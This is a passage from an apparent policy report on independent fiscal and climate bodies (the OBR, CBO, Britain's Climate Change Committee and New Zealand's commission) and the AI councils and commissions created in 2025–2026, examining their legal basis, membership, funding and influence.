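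On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of long-term bonds, and it eventually bought about £19 billion. Truss dismissed Kwarteng on 14 October, and his successor, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled most of the tax cuts three days later. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October, and in November Hunt presented new plans alongside a full OBR forecast.

The missing forecast was only one cause of the fall in bond prices. The tax cuts were large, interest rates were rising worldwide, and the government had just dismissed the Treasury's top official. A Bank of England economist, Gabor Pinter, later attributed at least half of the fall to forced selling by pension funds. Investors would have learned from a forecast how much the government expected to borrow, and ministers would have seen the size of the deficit during its preparation, before they committed themselves in public,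 though the cuts would have been no more affordable. Refusing the forecast also suggested that ministers expected it to be bad. The OBR had influence here partly because investors had come to rely on it and noticed its absence.

Labour won the 2024 election and passed the Budget Responsibility Act that September. If ministers announce large permanent tax or spending measures without a forecast, the OBR can now produce one on its own initiative. The threshold is 1% of national income, or about £32 billion in 2026–27. Kwarteng's tax cuts would have exceeded it, although temporary emergency measures such as the energy support could qualify for an exemption. Ministers can still go ahead with measures that the OBR expects to increase borrowing, and a later parliament could repeal the Act.

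### Do countries with councils budget better?

Governments' budget forecasts were too optimistic long before most governments had fiscal councils. In a 2011 study of 33 countries, the economist Jeffrey Frankel found that official forecasts overestimated the budget balance by an average of 0.2% of national income one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Councils might help most with the longer forecasts, where it takes longer for an optimistic assumption to be proved wrong.

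Debrun and Kinda (2014), two IMF economists, compiled the first cross-country dataset of fiscal councils in *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility*, covering 29 councils and features such as their legal independence, staff and duties. They then used data on 58 countries from 1990 to 2011 to test whether countries with councils had stronger primary balances (the budget balance before interest payments), controlling for factors such as public debt and the state of the economy. Having a council made no clear difference by itself, but primary balances were stronger where the council had operational independence, monitored a fiscal rule, supplied or assessed forecasts and had a strong presence in public debate.

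*Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019) used a later version of the dataset, covering 39 councils, and found that countries with councils had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and complied more often with fiscal rules, such as deficit limits. The number of councils has since risen to about 50.

These findings support councils, but a finance minister who wants honest forecasts may be more likely to set up an independent forecaster, and would probably have published better forecasts than other ministers even without one. Comparing each country's forecasts before and after it creates a council only partly solves this problem. Suppose a government overestimates its budget balance by 1% of national income before it has a council and by 0.4% afterwards. If the error in similar countries without councils falls from 1% to 0.6% over the same years, the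 council can explain only 0.2 points of the 0.6-point improvement. Even that estimate is unreliable if the government set up the council because it had already decided to forecast more carefully.

The European Union offers a somewhat better test, because rules adopted between 2011 and 2013 required euro countries to have independent bodies monitor their budgets, so even reluctant governments had to create councils. But the EU also tightened its fiscal rules in those years, and investors were watching deficits closely after the debt crisis, so it is hard to isolate the councils' effect. Well-designed councils are associated with better forecasts, but the evidence is too weak to establish how much of the improvement they cause.

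### Independent and still too optimistic

The OBR has no political reason to be optimistic, but it overestimated productivity growth for years, as OBR (2025) acknowledged. It had expected productivity growth to return towards its rate before the 2008 financial crisis, and each time this did not happen, it postponed the forecast recovery. Over about a decade it cut its assumption for medium-term productivity growth from around 2.2% a year to 1¼%. The largest single cut, according to the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, was 0.6 percentage points in November 2017.

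In November 2025 the OBR cut its productivity growth forecast by another 0.3 points, and its economic growth forecasts fell too, according to the BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* (2025). The new forecast had productivity growth rising from 0.7% in 2026 to 1.0% by 2030, according to Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*. The IPPR, a left-leaning think tank, had argued that the OBR should wait before making the cut, because official productivity figures were unusually unreliable and statisticians were likely to revise them.

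In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics revised its estimate of growth in output per hour from 2010 to 2024 from 0.4% to 1.0% a year. It had concluded that people took more holiday than earlier surveys suggested, so they had worked fewer hours to produce the same output. The OBR noted that this made its past forecasts look less over-optimistic in some years. However, estimated growth in output per worker, which matters more for wages and tax revenue, rose only from 0.6% to 0.7% a year. The IPPR was therefore right about the data, but the revision gives the Chancellor little extra money.

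An independent forecaster is not tempted to flatter a minister, but it can still make the same error as most of its profession. It was reasonable in 2010 to expect productivity to recover, but no longer by 2016. Publishing forecasts at least lets outsiders see the pattern of errors. With AI, relying on past trends could instead make forecasts too low, if nothing in recent data resembles what is coming.

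### The early release of November 2025

On the morning of 26 November 2025, the OBR's revised forecast was accessible on its website before Rachel Reeves, then the Chancellor, had presented her Budget. Journalists found it and reported its contents, including the lower growth figures. The office took the document down and apologised, according to Professional Adviser's *Early OBR reports downgrades UK growth outlook as fiscal headroom doubles* (2025). Its investigation reported on 1 December. Richard Hughes, the OBR's chair, resigned the same day, according to the OBR's *Headline news*.

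A second dispute concerned how Reeves had presented the forecast. In a speech on 4 November, she had linked difficult choices ahead to weak productivity. After the Budget, Hughes told the parliamentary committee that the forecast the OBR sent Reeves on 31 October showed the government meeting its main target with about £4 billion to spare, because higher wages and prices would bring in more tax. Opponents accused Reeves of exaggerating the shortfall. The government answered that £4 billion was too thin a margin. Publishing the earlier figures let people compare them with Reeves's account, which they could not have done if the forecast had stayed secret inside the Treasury.

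Afterwards, the Treasury published the March 2026 outlook on its own website once the Chancellor had finished speaking, according to the OBR's *Other news*, so a government department controlled when it was released. For the October 2026 Budget, the Treasury asked to see only one forecast before ministers chose their policies, instead of the several drafts it had seen previously. This reduces the scope for leaks and briefings, but it also leaves fewer drafts that could later be used to contradict a minister.

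It took more than seven months to replace the OBR's chair. The Chancellor nominated the economist Jonathan Haskel in June, and the parliamentary committee confirmed him in July, according to the notices collected with the OBR's *Autumn 2026 forecast date announced* (2026). The OBR's leadership had stayed in place through years of mistaken productivity forecasts, but its chair left over a website error, which critics could point to without having to argue about economics.

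### AI in the official forecasts

The American and British offices both now include AI in their central forecasts. In July 2025 an MP asked the Chancellor to request an OBR scenario in which AI speeds up productivity. HM Treasury replied in *Economic Situation* (2025) that all judgements about AI's effects on the forecast belonged to the OBR. The OBR, which is independent, therefore decides how much future AI revenue a Chancellor may count on.

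| | CBO | OBR |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect in the central forecast | 0.1 points a year on productivity growth, 2026 to 2036 | 0.2 points a year by the medium term |
| Larger effect considered | Wide uncertainty, with no separate AI scenario in the main forecast | Up to 0.8 points within ten years |
| Effect of different productivity growth on borrowing | About $300 billion over ten years for each 0.1 points | £50 billion lower or £40 billion higher in 2030–31 for 0.5 points either way |

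The American figure of 0.1 points comes from an analysis by the AEI, a conservative think tank. Over ten years it adds up to about 1% of national income, and Fortune (2026) reported the same estimate for 2036. That is roughly $460 billion on the CBO's projections of that year's output. CBO (2026) expects generative AI to support growth as early as 2027 and 2028, while lower immigration slows the growth of the workforce. The CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036.

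The Trump administration expects 3.0%. If productivity accounted for the whole gap of 1.2 points, deficits would differ by about $3.6 trillion over ten years. The president can publish the higher figure, but the CBO's lower one remains the basis for estimating what bills cost. By the same calculation, the AI gain that the CBO includes is worth about $300 billion, a small fraction of the $4.7 trillion cost of the 2025 law.

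American productivity growth rose from 1.3% a year before the pandemic to 2.4% after 2022, according to 虎嗅网's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese digest of Philip Luck's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Luck compared industries and found that the rise was linked to how much surplus staff firms had kept during the pandemic, and that none of six measures of AI use explained it. He warned that federal borrowing could be $2.2 trillion higher if the improvement faded. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on work done by June, also judged that AI's effect on total productivity had been small so far.

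These studies are good evidence against crediting AI with the recent rise, but much weaker evidence against the CBO's assumption, which is modest and concerns the coming decade. Businesses were still adopting AI, and earlier inventions such as the computer took years to affect national figures. *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt* (Bove, 2026) reported an estimate that productivity gains from AI could reduce American deficits by that amount. Longer lives, a smaller workforce and an AI arms race might offset much of the saving.

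British data are also unclear. The OBR reported that 30% of businesses used some form of AI in September 2026, twice the share two years earlier. Output per worker in information and communications grew at an annual rate of 7.6% between late 2024 and mid-2026. But growth also picked up in hotels and restaurants, where AI probably contributed less, and it slowed in finance. The OBR left its March forecast for underlying productivity growth unchanged.

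Its upper estimate is four times its central one. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported that most of any gain would arrive in the second half of the ten years, mostly after the period that the government's targets cover. Small AI gains still matter to those targets. If the 0.2 points applied in every year of the forecast, removing them would raise borrowing in 2030–31 by up to about £16 billion, on a simple scaling of the OBR's figures. The true effect is smaller because the gain builds up gradually, but the government's margin against its main target is only £15 billion, so whether a Chancellor meets it could depend on a judgement about AI that nobody can yet check.

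Both offices' productivity ranges mainly cover AI's effect on the rate of growth, and give less information about who receives the income. The OBR estimates that unemployment peaking at about 7% would add £20 billion a year to borrowing, in a scenario that does not depend on AI. It also notes that the British state taxes wages more heavily than any other kind of income. If AI moved £100 billion from wages, on which the state collects 35%, to profits, on which it collects 25%, the government would lose £10 billion a year even with national income and productivity exactly as forecast.

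## Britain's Climate Change Committee

The Climate Change Committee, which parliament created in 2008, monitors Britain's progress towards a target for 2050 that only parliament can change. The Office for Budget Responsibility, by contrast, checks the government against fiscal targets that a new Chancellor can rewrite. The committee's subject is also closer to AI transition policy, because cutting emissions means changing power stations, cars, homes, farms and factories over several decades, and no single ministry controls them all.

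### The 2008 Act

The Climate Change Act passed its final Commons vote in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3. It required Britain to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 80% below their 1990 level by 2050. In 2019 a Conservative government raised the target to net zero, which means removals, for example by new forests, must balance any remaining emissions.

A distant target puts little pressure on ministers who will have left office long before it is due. The Act therefore divides the period into five-year carbon budgets, each capping total emissions. Ministers must set each budget about twelve years before it begins, so that companies planning power stations or car factories know the limit in advance. The long notice also makes it easier for ministers to accept a strict budget, because they will rarely be the ones who have to meet it.

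The committee has a chair, up to eight other experts and a small staff. It recommends a level for each carbon budget, and ministers must take the advice into account before they put the budget to parliament. If they choose a different level, they have to publish their reasons. They must then prepare policies to meet the budget and report on them to parliament. The committee reports on progress every year by 30 June, and the government has to reply by 15 October. The committee cannot spend money, make rules or block a decision.

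### One budget, from advice to progress report

In December 2020 the committee recommended a limit of 965 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for the sixth carbon budget, which covers 2033 to 2037. This unit weights each gas by how much it warms the planet over a century, so a tonne of methane counts as roughly 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The limit averages 193 million tonnes a year. Britain emitted about 522 million tonnes in 2019, so annual emissions would have to fall by 63% in about sixteen years.

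The committee calculated its figure by estimating how fast each sector could change. Cars last about fifteen years, for example, so petrol cars will still be common in 2050 unless sales end by about 2035. The committee recommended ending sales in 2032. It made similar estimates for boilers, factories and farms and added up the results. The limit applies to the five-year total, so emissions of 220, 205, 190, 180 and 170 million tonnes would meet it exactly, even though the first two years are above the average.

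Boris Johnson's government accepted the figure in April 2021, and parliament approved it that June. In October the government published its Net Zero Strategy, which set out policies meant to deliver the cuts. From then on, the committee assessed in its annual reports whether the policies were enough. In 2023 it said it was markedly less confident than a year earlier that Britain would meet its goals from 2030 onwards. In 2024 it found credible plans for only about a third of the cuts needed to meet Britain's 2030 pledge under the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

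The latest report is more favourable. According to Zemo's *Climate Change Committee urges faster electrification in latest progress report*, the committee credited the government with closing some gaps and producing more credible plans. But the government had no plan for 17% of the cuts needed for 2030. British emissions are now about half their 1990 level, mostly because the power sector has become cleaner. Transport has made far less progress.

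### Influence on ministers and MPs

Governments have set all seven carbon budgets at or very close to the level that the committee recommended, at least once over the objections of senior ministers. In 2011 the business secretary, Vince Cable, and the Treasury resisted the proposed fourth budget of 1,950 million tonnes for 2023 to 2027. David Cameron, the prime minister, backed the energy secretary, and the government accepted the figure on condition that it could review it in 2014. The committee then advised that the Act allowed a change only if circumstances had changed significantly, and that they had not, and the government left the budget unchanged.

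Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan, then at the London School of Economics, studied the committee's influence in two papers. For one, they examined references to the committee in parliamentary debates. Members of all the main parties cited it as a source of facts, often to press ministers to do more. For the other, they interviewed about thirty people who had worked on or around climate policy, including officials, politicians and campaigners. The interviewees thought the Climate Change Act had given policy a steadier direction and improved the debate, with the clearest effects in the power sector. They were less impressed by its ability to make governments close the gap between targets and policies.

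Both methods have weaknesses. An MP who quotes the committee may have chosen a position first and then looked for support. People who have spent years working with a law are also likely to think it matters. European rules, a carbon tax and cheaper wind turbines also helped clean up the power sector. The 2011 dispute is stronger evidence, because powerful ministers wanted a different result and did not get it.

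### Campaigners in court

The committee cannot sue the government, but campaigners can, and Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project challenged the Net Zero Strategy in the High Court. Officials had estimated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95% of the cuts needed for the sixth budget. The government left this estimate out of the strategy it presented to parliament, and the minister who approved the strategy had not seen how much each policy would contribute. In July 2022 the court ruled that the government had broken the Act and ordered it to produce a new report by the end of March 2023.

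The same groups challenged the new plan and won again in May 2024. The minister had approved it assuming its policies would achieve their full savings, without enough information about the risks. If ten policies would each save 10 million tonnes and each has an 80% chance of working, the full savings add up to 100 million tonnes, but the average outcome is 80 million. The government published a third version in October 2025, more than four years after parliament had approved the budget.

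The courts made ministers show their calculations, which is a gain for a body that can only advise. But judges review how a minister reached a decision, not whether the policies are good enough. In 2018 the High Court refused to hear a claim that the government should tighten the 2050 target. Campaigners also have to find the money to sue. One group, Carbon Reckoning, used crowdfunding to hold the government to the Act and had collected £23,287 in 555 pledges with a day left in its campaign.

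### Weak control over delivery

Ministers can reply to the committee much more easily than they can act on its advice. In September 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, postponed the end of new petrol car sales from 2030 to 2035 without first asking the committee how this would affect the carbon budgets. Labour later restored the 2030 date, but in September 2026 the Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026) listed a possible weakening of the 2030 targets for electric car sales among the topics for its questions to the Climate Change Committee. Ministers can also leave posts empty, as when the Climate Change Committee had only an interim chair for about two years after June 2023.

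Britain met its first three carbon budgets, but only partly because of policy. Emissions in the third period, 2018 to 2022, were about 15% below the limit, and some of that was due to the pandemic and high gas prices. The Act lets ministers carry a surplus forward into the next budget after taking the committee's advice. The committee advised against it because the fall in emissions during lockdowns did not come from lasting changes such as home insulation.

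### The end of agreement between the parties

The seventh budget, for 2038 to 2042, went through the same steps with much less support. In February 2025 the committee recommended a limit of 535 million tonnes, with emissions 87% below their 1990 level by 2040. It argued that this would help cut household costs by £1,400 (Carbon Brief, *Reducing emissions 87% by 2040 would help 'cut household costs by £1,400'*, 2025). The committee published further analysis in March 2026, and MPs voted that June, in the same week that its *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) reached parliament. The budget passed comfortably with Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green votes, but the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed it (Holder, *'A decisive moment'*, 2026).

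In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (Ward, 2025) disputed her reasons. In November 2026 she said that all Conservative candidates must support repeal. *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign 'covenant' on leaving ECHR* (Self, 2026) reported that the rule also applies to sitting MPs. Badenoch called the Act Labour's, although Conservative MPs had voted for it and a Conservative government had strengthened it.

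The threat of repeal can weaken the carbon budgets even before an election. Suppose a battery factory will earn £90 million if the Act survives and lose £60 million if it is repealed. Investors can expect a profit only if they think the chance of repeal is below 60%, and cautious investors will want it to be lower still. Announcing budgets twelve years ahead helps companies only if they expect the next few governments to keep those budgets.

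### New Zealand's commission

New Zealand adopted much of the British design in the Climate Change Response (Zero Carbon) Amendment Act 2019, which parliament passed by 119 votes to 1. The act created a Climate Change Commission to advise on five-year emissions budgets and monitor progress.

| Question | Britain's committee | New Zealand's commission |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of 2008 | Act of 2019, amending an Act of 2002 |
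| Appointment and dismissal | British and devolved ministers appoint jointly, and can remove members only on limited grounds | Governor-general appoints after ministers consult the parties in parliament, and can dismiss only for just cause |
| Funding | British and devolved governments | Government budget |
| Choice of questions | Mostly set by law, with requests from ministers | Mostly set by law, with requests from ministers |
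| Members | Experts | Experts |
| Powers | None over policy | None over policy |
| Duty to respond | By 15 October each year, with reasons if a budget differs from the advice | Within three months of the annual report, though ministers proposed in 2026 to relax this |

Rosenberg thought legal duties might explain why some New Zealand commissions had lasted. This commission is a test of whether such duties protect a body, but in early 2025 Rosenberg thought it was too soon to tell.

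The commission had advised the government in late 2024 to adopt stronger targets for 2050. Ministers refused. They acknowledged that a stronger target would improve energy security and health, but cited modelling that it would leave national output 2.2% lower in 2050, as RNZ (2025) reported on 4 December 2025. Four days later they introduced a bill to lower the target for cutting methane from 24–47% below 2017 levels to 14–24%. Parliament passed the bill through every stage on 9 December, according to the legislative history in the Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2025.

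Ministers introduced a second bill in July 2026. It would remove the commission's duties to advise on policy before the government writes its plan for meeting an emissions budget and to consult the public about the level of the budgets. The commission would deliver its annual monitoring report in April, and the government could respond at any time in the same calendar year, so the longest permitted wait would grow from three months to about eight.

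According to the Ministry for the Environment's *About the amendment Bill* (2026), the changes remove duplication, and the commission will still monitor progress and advise on budgets. The bill's critics suspect that ministers want less criticism. Lawyers for Climate Action's *Changes announced to the Climate Change Response Act 2002* pointed out that ministers had ignored several recommendations in the commission's last advice on a plan, including one to expand a fair transition strategy that the government scrapped. Robert McLachlan, a mathematician at Massey University, told RNZ that the commission had found the government's plan "wholly inadequate". Both accounts can be true, since some steps did overlap and ministers had reason to avoid criticism.

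The commission still has some influence. The July bill would also have required the government to make decisions on its carbon market, such as how many emission permits to sell, every two years instead of every year. Ministers dropped this change in August after hearing from the commission and others.

The commission's future now depends on coalition talks. After the November 2026 election, the outgoing coalition was one seat short of a majority and needed the Opportunity party, whose conditions include keeping the commission. ACT, an existing coalition member, wants to abolish it and give its monitoring work to a ministry, according to News Wire's *Opportunity says the status quo on climate would meet its coalition bottom* (2026). ACT's proposal shows that legal duties offer limited protection. They ensure that someone has to do the work, but a government can amend the law to give it to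 an official who answers to a minister.

### Why the design needs a number

Every stage of the British Act relies on adding up emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a cement works causes the same warming as a tonne from a car, so ministers can make up for slow progress in one sector with faster progress in another. The committee can report that 17% of the necessary cuts have no plan, and a court can learn that a strategy's policies add up to 95% of what the law requires. Without a common unit, the government could answer each criticism by pointing to an improvement elsewhere.

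The committee's work on adaptation is evidence that numerical targets matter. Every two years it reports on how well the country is adapting to floods, heat and drought, for which the Act sets no numerical target. The committee has repeatedly asked ministers to define success. Campaigners challenged the government's adaptation programme in court, partly because its objectives were vague, but the High Court dismissed the case in October 2024. The same committee works on both emissions and adaptation under the same Act, so the lack of a target probably explains some of the difference between the two. But adaptation has also had less money and public attention.

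Even emissions are an imperfect measure. If a British steelworks closes and its customers import steel instead, British emissions fall but global emissions may not. New Zealand gives methane a separate target because it breaks down in the air within decades, while carbon dioxide accumulates. Legislators can also abolish a clear target. The Child Poverty Act of 2010 required British governments to meet four numerical targets by 2020, including a relative poverty rate below 10%. Parliament abolished the targets in 2016, when the government was likely to miss them.

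AI transition policy has no single measure of progress like tonnes of emissions. Suppose AI raises national output by 2%, moves 3% of national income from wages to profits and makes a serious cyberattack slightly more likely. Nobody can say whether the country is on track without first deciding how much each change matters, which is a political choice. Governments with climate targets all want lower emissions, but governments disagree about the direction they want for AI, and most want firms to use more of it while fearing some of the consequences. Economists know roughly how much a heat pump programme will save, but have no comparable estimates for policies on AI and jobs. A limit set twelve years ahead would also be hard to justify when forecasters cannot agree on what AI will do in the next two years.

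Narrower targets could still work. A government could promise that 90% of workers who lose their jobs will be back in work within a year at close to their old pay, and measure this from tax records. If 200,000 people lost their jobs and 150,000 met the standard, the shortfall would be 30,000 people. Nobody would need to prove that AI had caused the losses, just as a tonne of emissions counts towards a carbon budget whatever its cause. But this target would miss young people who had never been hired, so the government would need a second one for people leaving school and college, and neither would cover safety or the public finances. Because these targets could not be added into a single total, ministers could meet the easy ones and describe the result as progress.

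## The AI councils and commissions of 2025 and 2026

Britain's Climate Change Committee measures ministers against a target that parliament set. The AI bodies that governments created in 2025 and 2026 instead work from strategies, usually written by those same governments. Several are chaired by a president or prime minister, who can settle disputes between ministries in a way that a purely advisory body cannot, but a council is unlikely to publish criticism of its own chair.

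### Coordinating, studying and advising

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has chaired Singapore's National AI Council, a coordination body, since it began in February 2026. *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, gives the council the job of setting direction and driving the country's work on AI. Its most concrete projects are four national "AI Missions", in advanced manufacturing, financial services, connectivity and healthcare. A mission needs several departments at once. A hospital that wants to use AI on patient records, for example, depends on health officials, data rules, computing power and trained staff. If one ministry holds things up, the prime minister can overrule it.

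Japan's parliament created a similar body, the AI Strategic Headquarters, through the AI Promotion Act of 2025. The prime minister heads it, and every cabinet minister is a member. It drafts a national basic plan for AI, and the cabinet adopted the first one in December 2025. The plan has four headings: using AI, building it, making it trustworthy and working alongside it. The last covers changes in jobs and industries.

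The president chairs South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, which includes ministers and dozens of outside experts. A previous president set up its predecessor in 2024, and Lee Jae-myung's government rebuilt that body as the current committee in September 2025. Three months later, the committee published a draft action plan with 98 tasks for government.

Britain's AI Taskforce, launched in July 2026, sits in the prime minister's office. In *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the Cabinet Office says the taskforce will direct and carry out the government's AI strategy and lead the spread of AI through the public sector. It is modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, which the Cabinet Office praises for its clear accountability to the prime minister.

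Accountability in the AI version is harder to follow. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser and science minister, chairs the Taskforce and reports to the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it. The Taskforce reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. A director general, Ollie Ilott, runs it day to day, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). In September the government made Jade Leung a security adviser to the Taskforce and, at the same time, vice-chair of the AI Security Institute, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Vaccine Taskforce had billions of pounds to buy one kind of product, whereas the AI Taskforce is meant to improve public services and raise growth, so people can disagree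 for years about whether it has succeeded.

Britain gave the economic research to a separate body, the AI Economics Institute, in June 2026. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), the closest thing the institute has to terms of reference, describes it as a joint research organisation of the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that is "not a policy-setting body". The institute collects evidence on how AI affects productivity, jobs and growth, and builds models and scenarios, while departments continue to make the decisions.

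Prime Minister Mark Carney launched Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence in October 2026. The council has twelve members and one ex officio member, and it advises on AI for All, the national strategy that the government had already adopted. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its subjects include faster adoption, Canadian AI companies, computing infrastructure, safety and the protection of democracy. Ministers and departments remain accountable for policy.

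In the United States, the proposed federal body exists only as a bill, the Economy of the Future Commission Act, which Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced in March 2026. Like the automation commission of the 1960s, it would study the problem, recommend laws and dissolve. Two privately hosted American bodies are already doing similar work. The conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and the more left-leaning Urban Institute host a commission, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, runs a task force with the chip maker Nvidia.

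### Legal basis

Statutes establish Japan's headquarters and South Korea's committee. The South Korean committee began under a presidential decree and gained its statutory basis when the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Governments set up the British, Canadian and Singaporean bodies by executive decision, so a later prime minister can close or reorganize them without a parliamentary vote.

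Britain's AI Economics Institute opened on 8 June. Six weeks later a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, one of the institute's two parent departments. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* that most of DSIT's work went to a new business department and some of its digital duties elsewhere. The same week, the government moved the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems for dangers, into the prime minister's office. The announcement did not mention the Economics Institute.

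The Economics Institute survived and later received more money, so the reorganisation did it no obvious harm. But the two institutes are supposed to build scenarios together, and DSIT is no longer a parent of both. An economist estimating how many office jobs an AI system could do in 2029 needs the security institute's view of what AI will be capable of by then. Officials in different parts of government now have to arrange that exchange.

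### The American bill after the midterm elections

The U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026) was referred to a committee. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January, it will lapse, and Warner and Rounds will have to reintroduce it.

A change of majority in Congress would alter the commission's membership even if the bill stayed the same. The majority leaders in each chamber would appoint three members each, and the minority leaders two each, so a party that controls both chambers would appoint six of the ten voting members. Those six appointments would go to Republicans under the outgoing Congress and to Democrats under the new one. The deputy secretaries of education, labour, commerce and the Treasury, all chosen by President Trump's administration,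 would also sit on the commission without a vote.

The bill calls for "consensus" recommendations, but a simple majority of those present and voting can adopt them, and seven members make a quorum. The majority party's six appointees could therefore outvote the other four if one more member attended. That member might be one of the deputy secretaries, since the text does not limit the quorum to voting members. The co-chairs, who must come from different parties and different chambers, would have more reason to compromise, because a report adopted on a party-line vote would give the other party an easy excuse to ignore it.

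### Who appoints the members and who sits on the bodies

Prime ministers and presidents chose most members of these bodies and usually put ministers or senior officials in charge. Canada's council is the main exception, since most of its members come from outside government. They include Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI and a prominent voice on its dangers, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the economist Ajay Agrawal. Members from industry include Michelle Zatlyn, who co-founded the internet company Cloudflare; Jordan Jacobs, who co-founded a fund that invests in AI companies; and Sanja Fidler, who joined Nvidia to lead its Toronto research laboratory.

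The council's members know the technology, but none of them leads a trade union. They can therefore tell the council about companies' difficulties in adopting AI, but it will have to ask outsiders about workers' difficulties. Singapore relies on its established cooperation between government, employers and unions to help workers into new roles. In Britain, the Economics Institute has taken over a unit on the future of work that already dealt with unions, and the government has promised an advisory board drawn from universities, business and labour-market institutions.

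Under the American bill, each of the four congressional leaders would appoint one serving member of Congress, and the remaining six members would be outsiders with expertise in AI, education, retraining or taxation. The bill reserves no seats for employers or unions, whereas Congress gave the two groups equal numbers of seats in 1964. *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, lists endorsements from Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, universities, research groups and an association of human-resources managers, but none from a union.

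Having legislators as members is an improvement on the 1964 commission, whose members all came from outside government and could not introduce bills. The conflict-of-interest rule is also much stricter, barring leaders from appointing anyone with a personal or financial interest in the commission's work. It would probably exclude the head of an AI company, whereas IBM's Thomas Watson sat on the 1964 commission. It might also exclude many of the people who know most about how companies use AI, depending on how strictly the leaders read it.

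Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, chairs Britain's Economics Institute. The institute has no statutory independence, but Johnson has a professorship in the United States and an established reputation, so he does not need the job and could resign in public if ministers suppressed a finding. This protects the institute only while someone like him is chair. Johnson has long argued that new technology raises ordinary workers' incomes only when people direct it to that end, and the institute's research questions include the conditions for "pro-worker AI".

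### Money

Britain's October Budget package included far more money for security than for economics. HM Treasury, in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), announced £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and how the country should prepare. The AI Security Institute received an additional £120 million, and a programme on biological threats received £165 million. The employment minister, Andrew Western, put the additional money for the Economics Institute at £23 million in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), which may be the same £10 million a year over a little more than two years.

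Cost explains part of the gap. Testing advanced AI systems takes a great deal of computing power and engineers whom AI companies also want to hire, while economists mainly need data. Even so, £10 million a year would pay for a serious research group, and the Economics Institute depends on the Treasury for the money, as New Zealand's Planning Council once did.

The American commission would receive $5.25 million over about 17 months. The 1960s commission had a limit of $1 million, roughly $10 million today, so the new one would have about half as much in real terms and more subjects to cover. It could borrow federal staff without paying for them and accept gifts of services and property, though not money, from outside government. An AI company could therefore give the commission free use of its systems, or free analysis, even if none of its executives could be members.

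The two private bodies raise harder questions about money. The AEI–Urban commission invites "philanthropic, corporate, and individual investors" to support it, according to the Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce*, but the commission's home page does not name any donors. Its co-chairs, former Democratic commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Republican House Speaker Paul Ryan, are prominent enough that the commission is unlikely to simply serve one company. Still, readers of its tax advice would want to know whether firms that might pay those taxes had contributed.

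The other body has Nvidia in its name. Nvidia sells most of the specialised chips that run AI, so it gains when employers, schools and governments use more AI. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) lists the task force's recommendations, including subsidised AI accounts and usage credits for students and small businesses, and more AI access in rural schools and libraries. These ideas may be good, but they would also raise demand for Nvidia's products.

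The task force also made proposals that Nvidia has no obvious reason to want, such as an "AI Prosperity Fund", which could draw on revenue from the AI sector to pay for training and job changes. But it named no amount and no tax, and it suggested redirecting existing training money as an alternative. Corporate sponsorship may not have changed any of the wording, but it makes it hard to tell whether the task force left the amount open because the question is difficult or because its sponsor would have objected.

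### Who picks the questions and who publishes the answers

The coordination bodies consider questions that come from the strategies they carry out. Britain's Taskforce exists to deliver the prime minister's AI agenda, and Japan's headquarters works through the basic plan. This helps them get things done, but makes them less likely to ask whether the strategy itself is mistaken.

The AI Economics Institute has a broader programme. Its prospectus, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), includes questions about how AI affects workers of different ages, skills, incomes and regions, and whether income is shifting from labour to capital. The institute plans dashboards so that departments can see changes early, and scenarios over short, medium and long periods that cover prices, jobs and the public finances. The scenarios are supposed to explore different speeds of adoption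 and different ways the economy might adjust, such as whether displaced workers find similar jobs or drop out of work. A body preparing for an uncertain technology ought to do this, but government priorities will shape the research, so the institute may have trouble starting work on a problem that ministers would prefer to ignore.

The prospectus also promises that the institute will publish "selected analysis" where it supports open debate. Neither founding paper specifies who makes the selection. Because the institute is part of government and has no statute, its parent departments presumably make the final decision. The Office for Budget Responsibility, by contrast, must publish its forecasts even if the Chancellor dislikes them.

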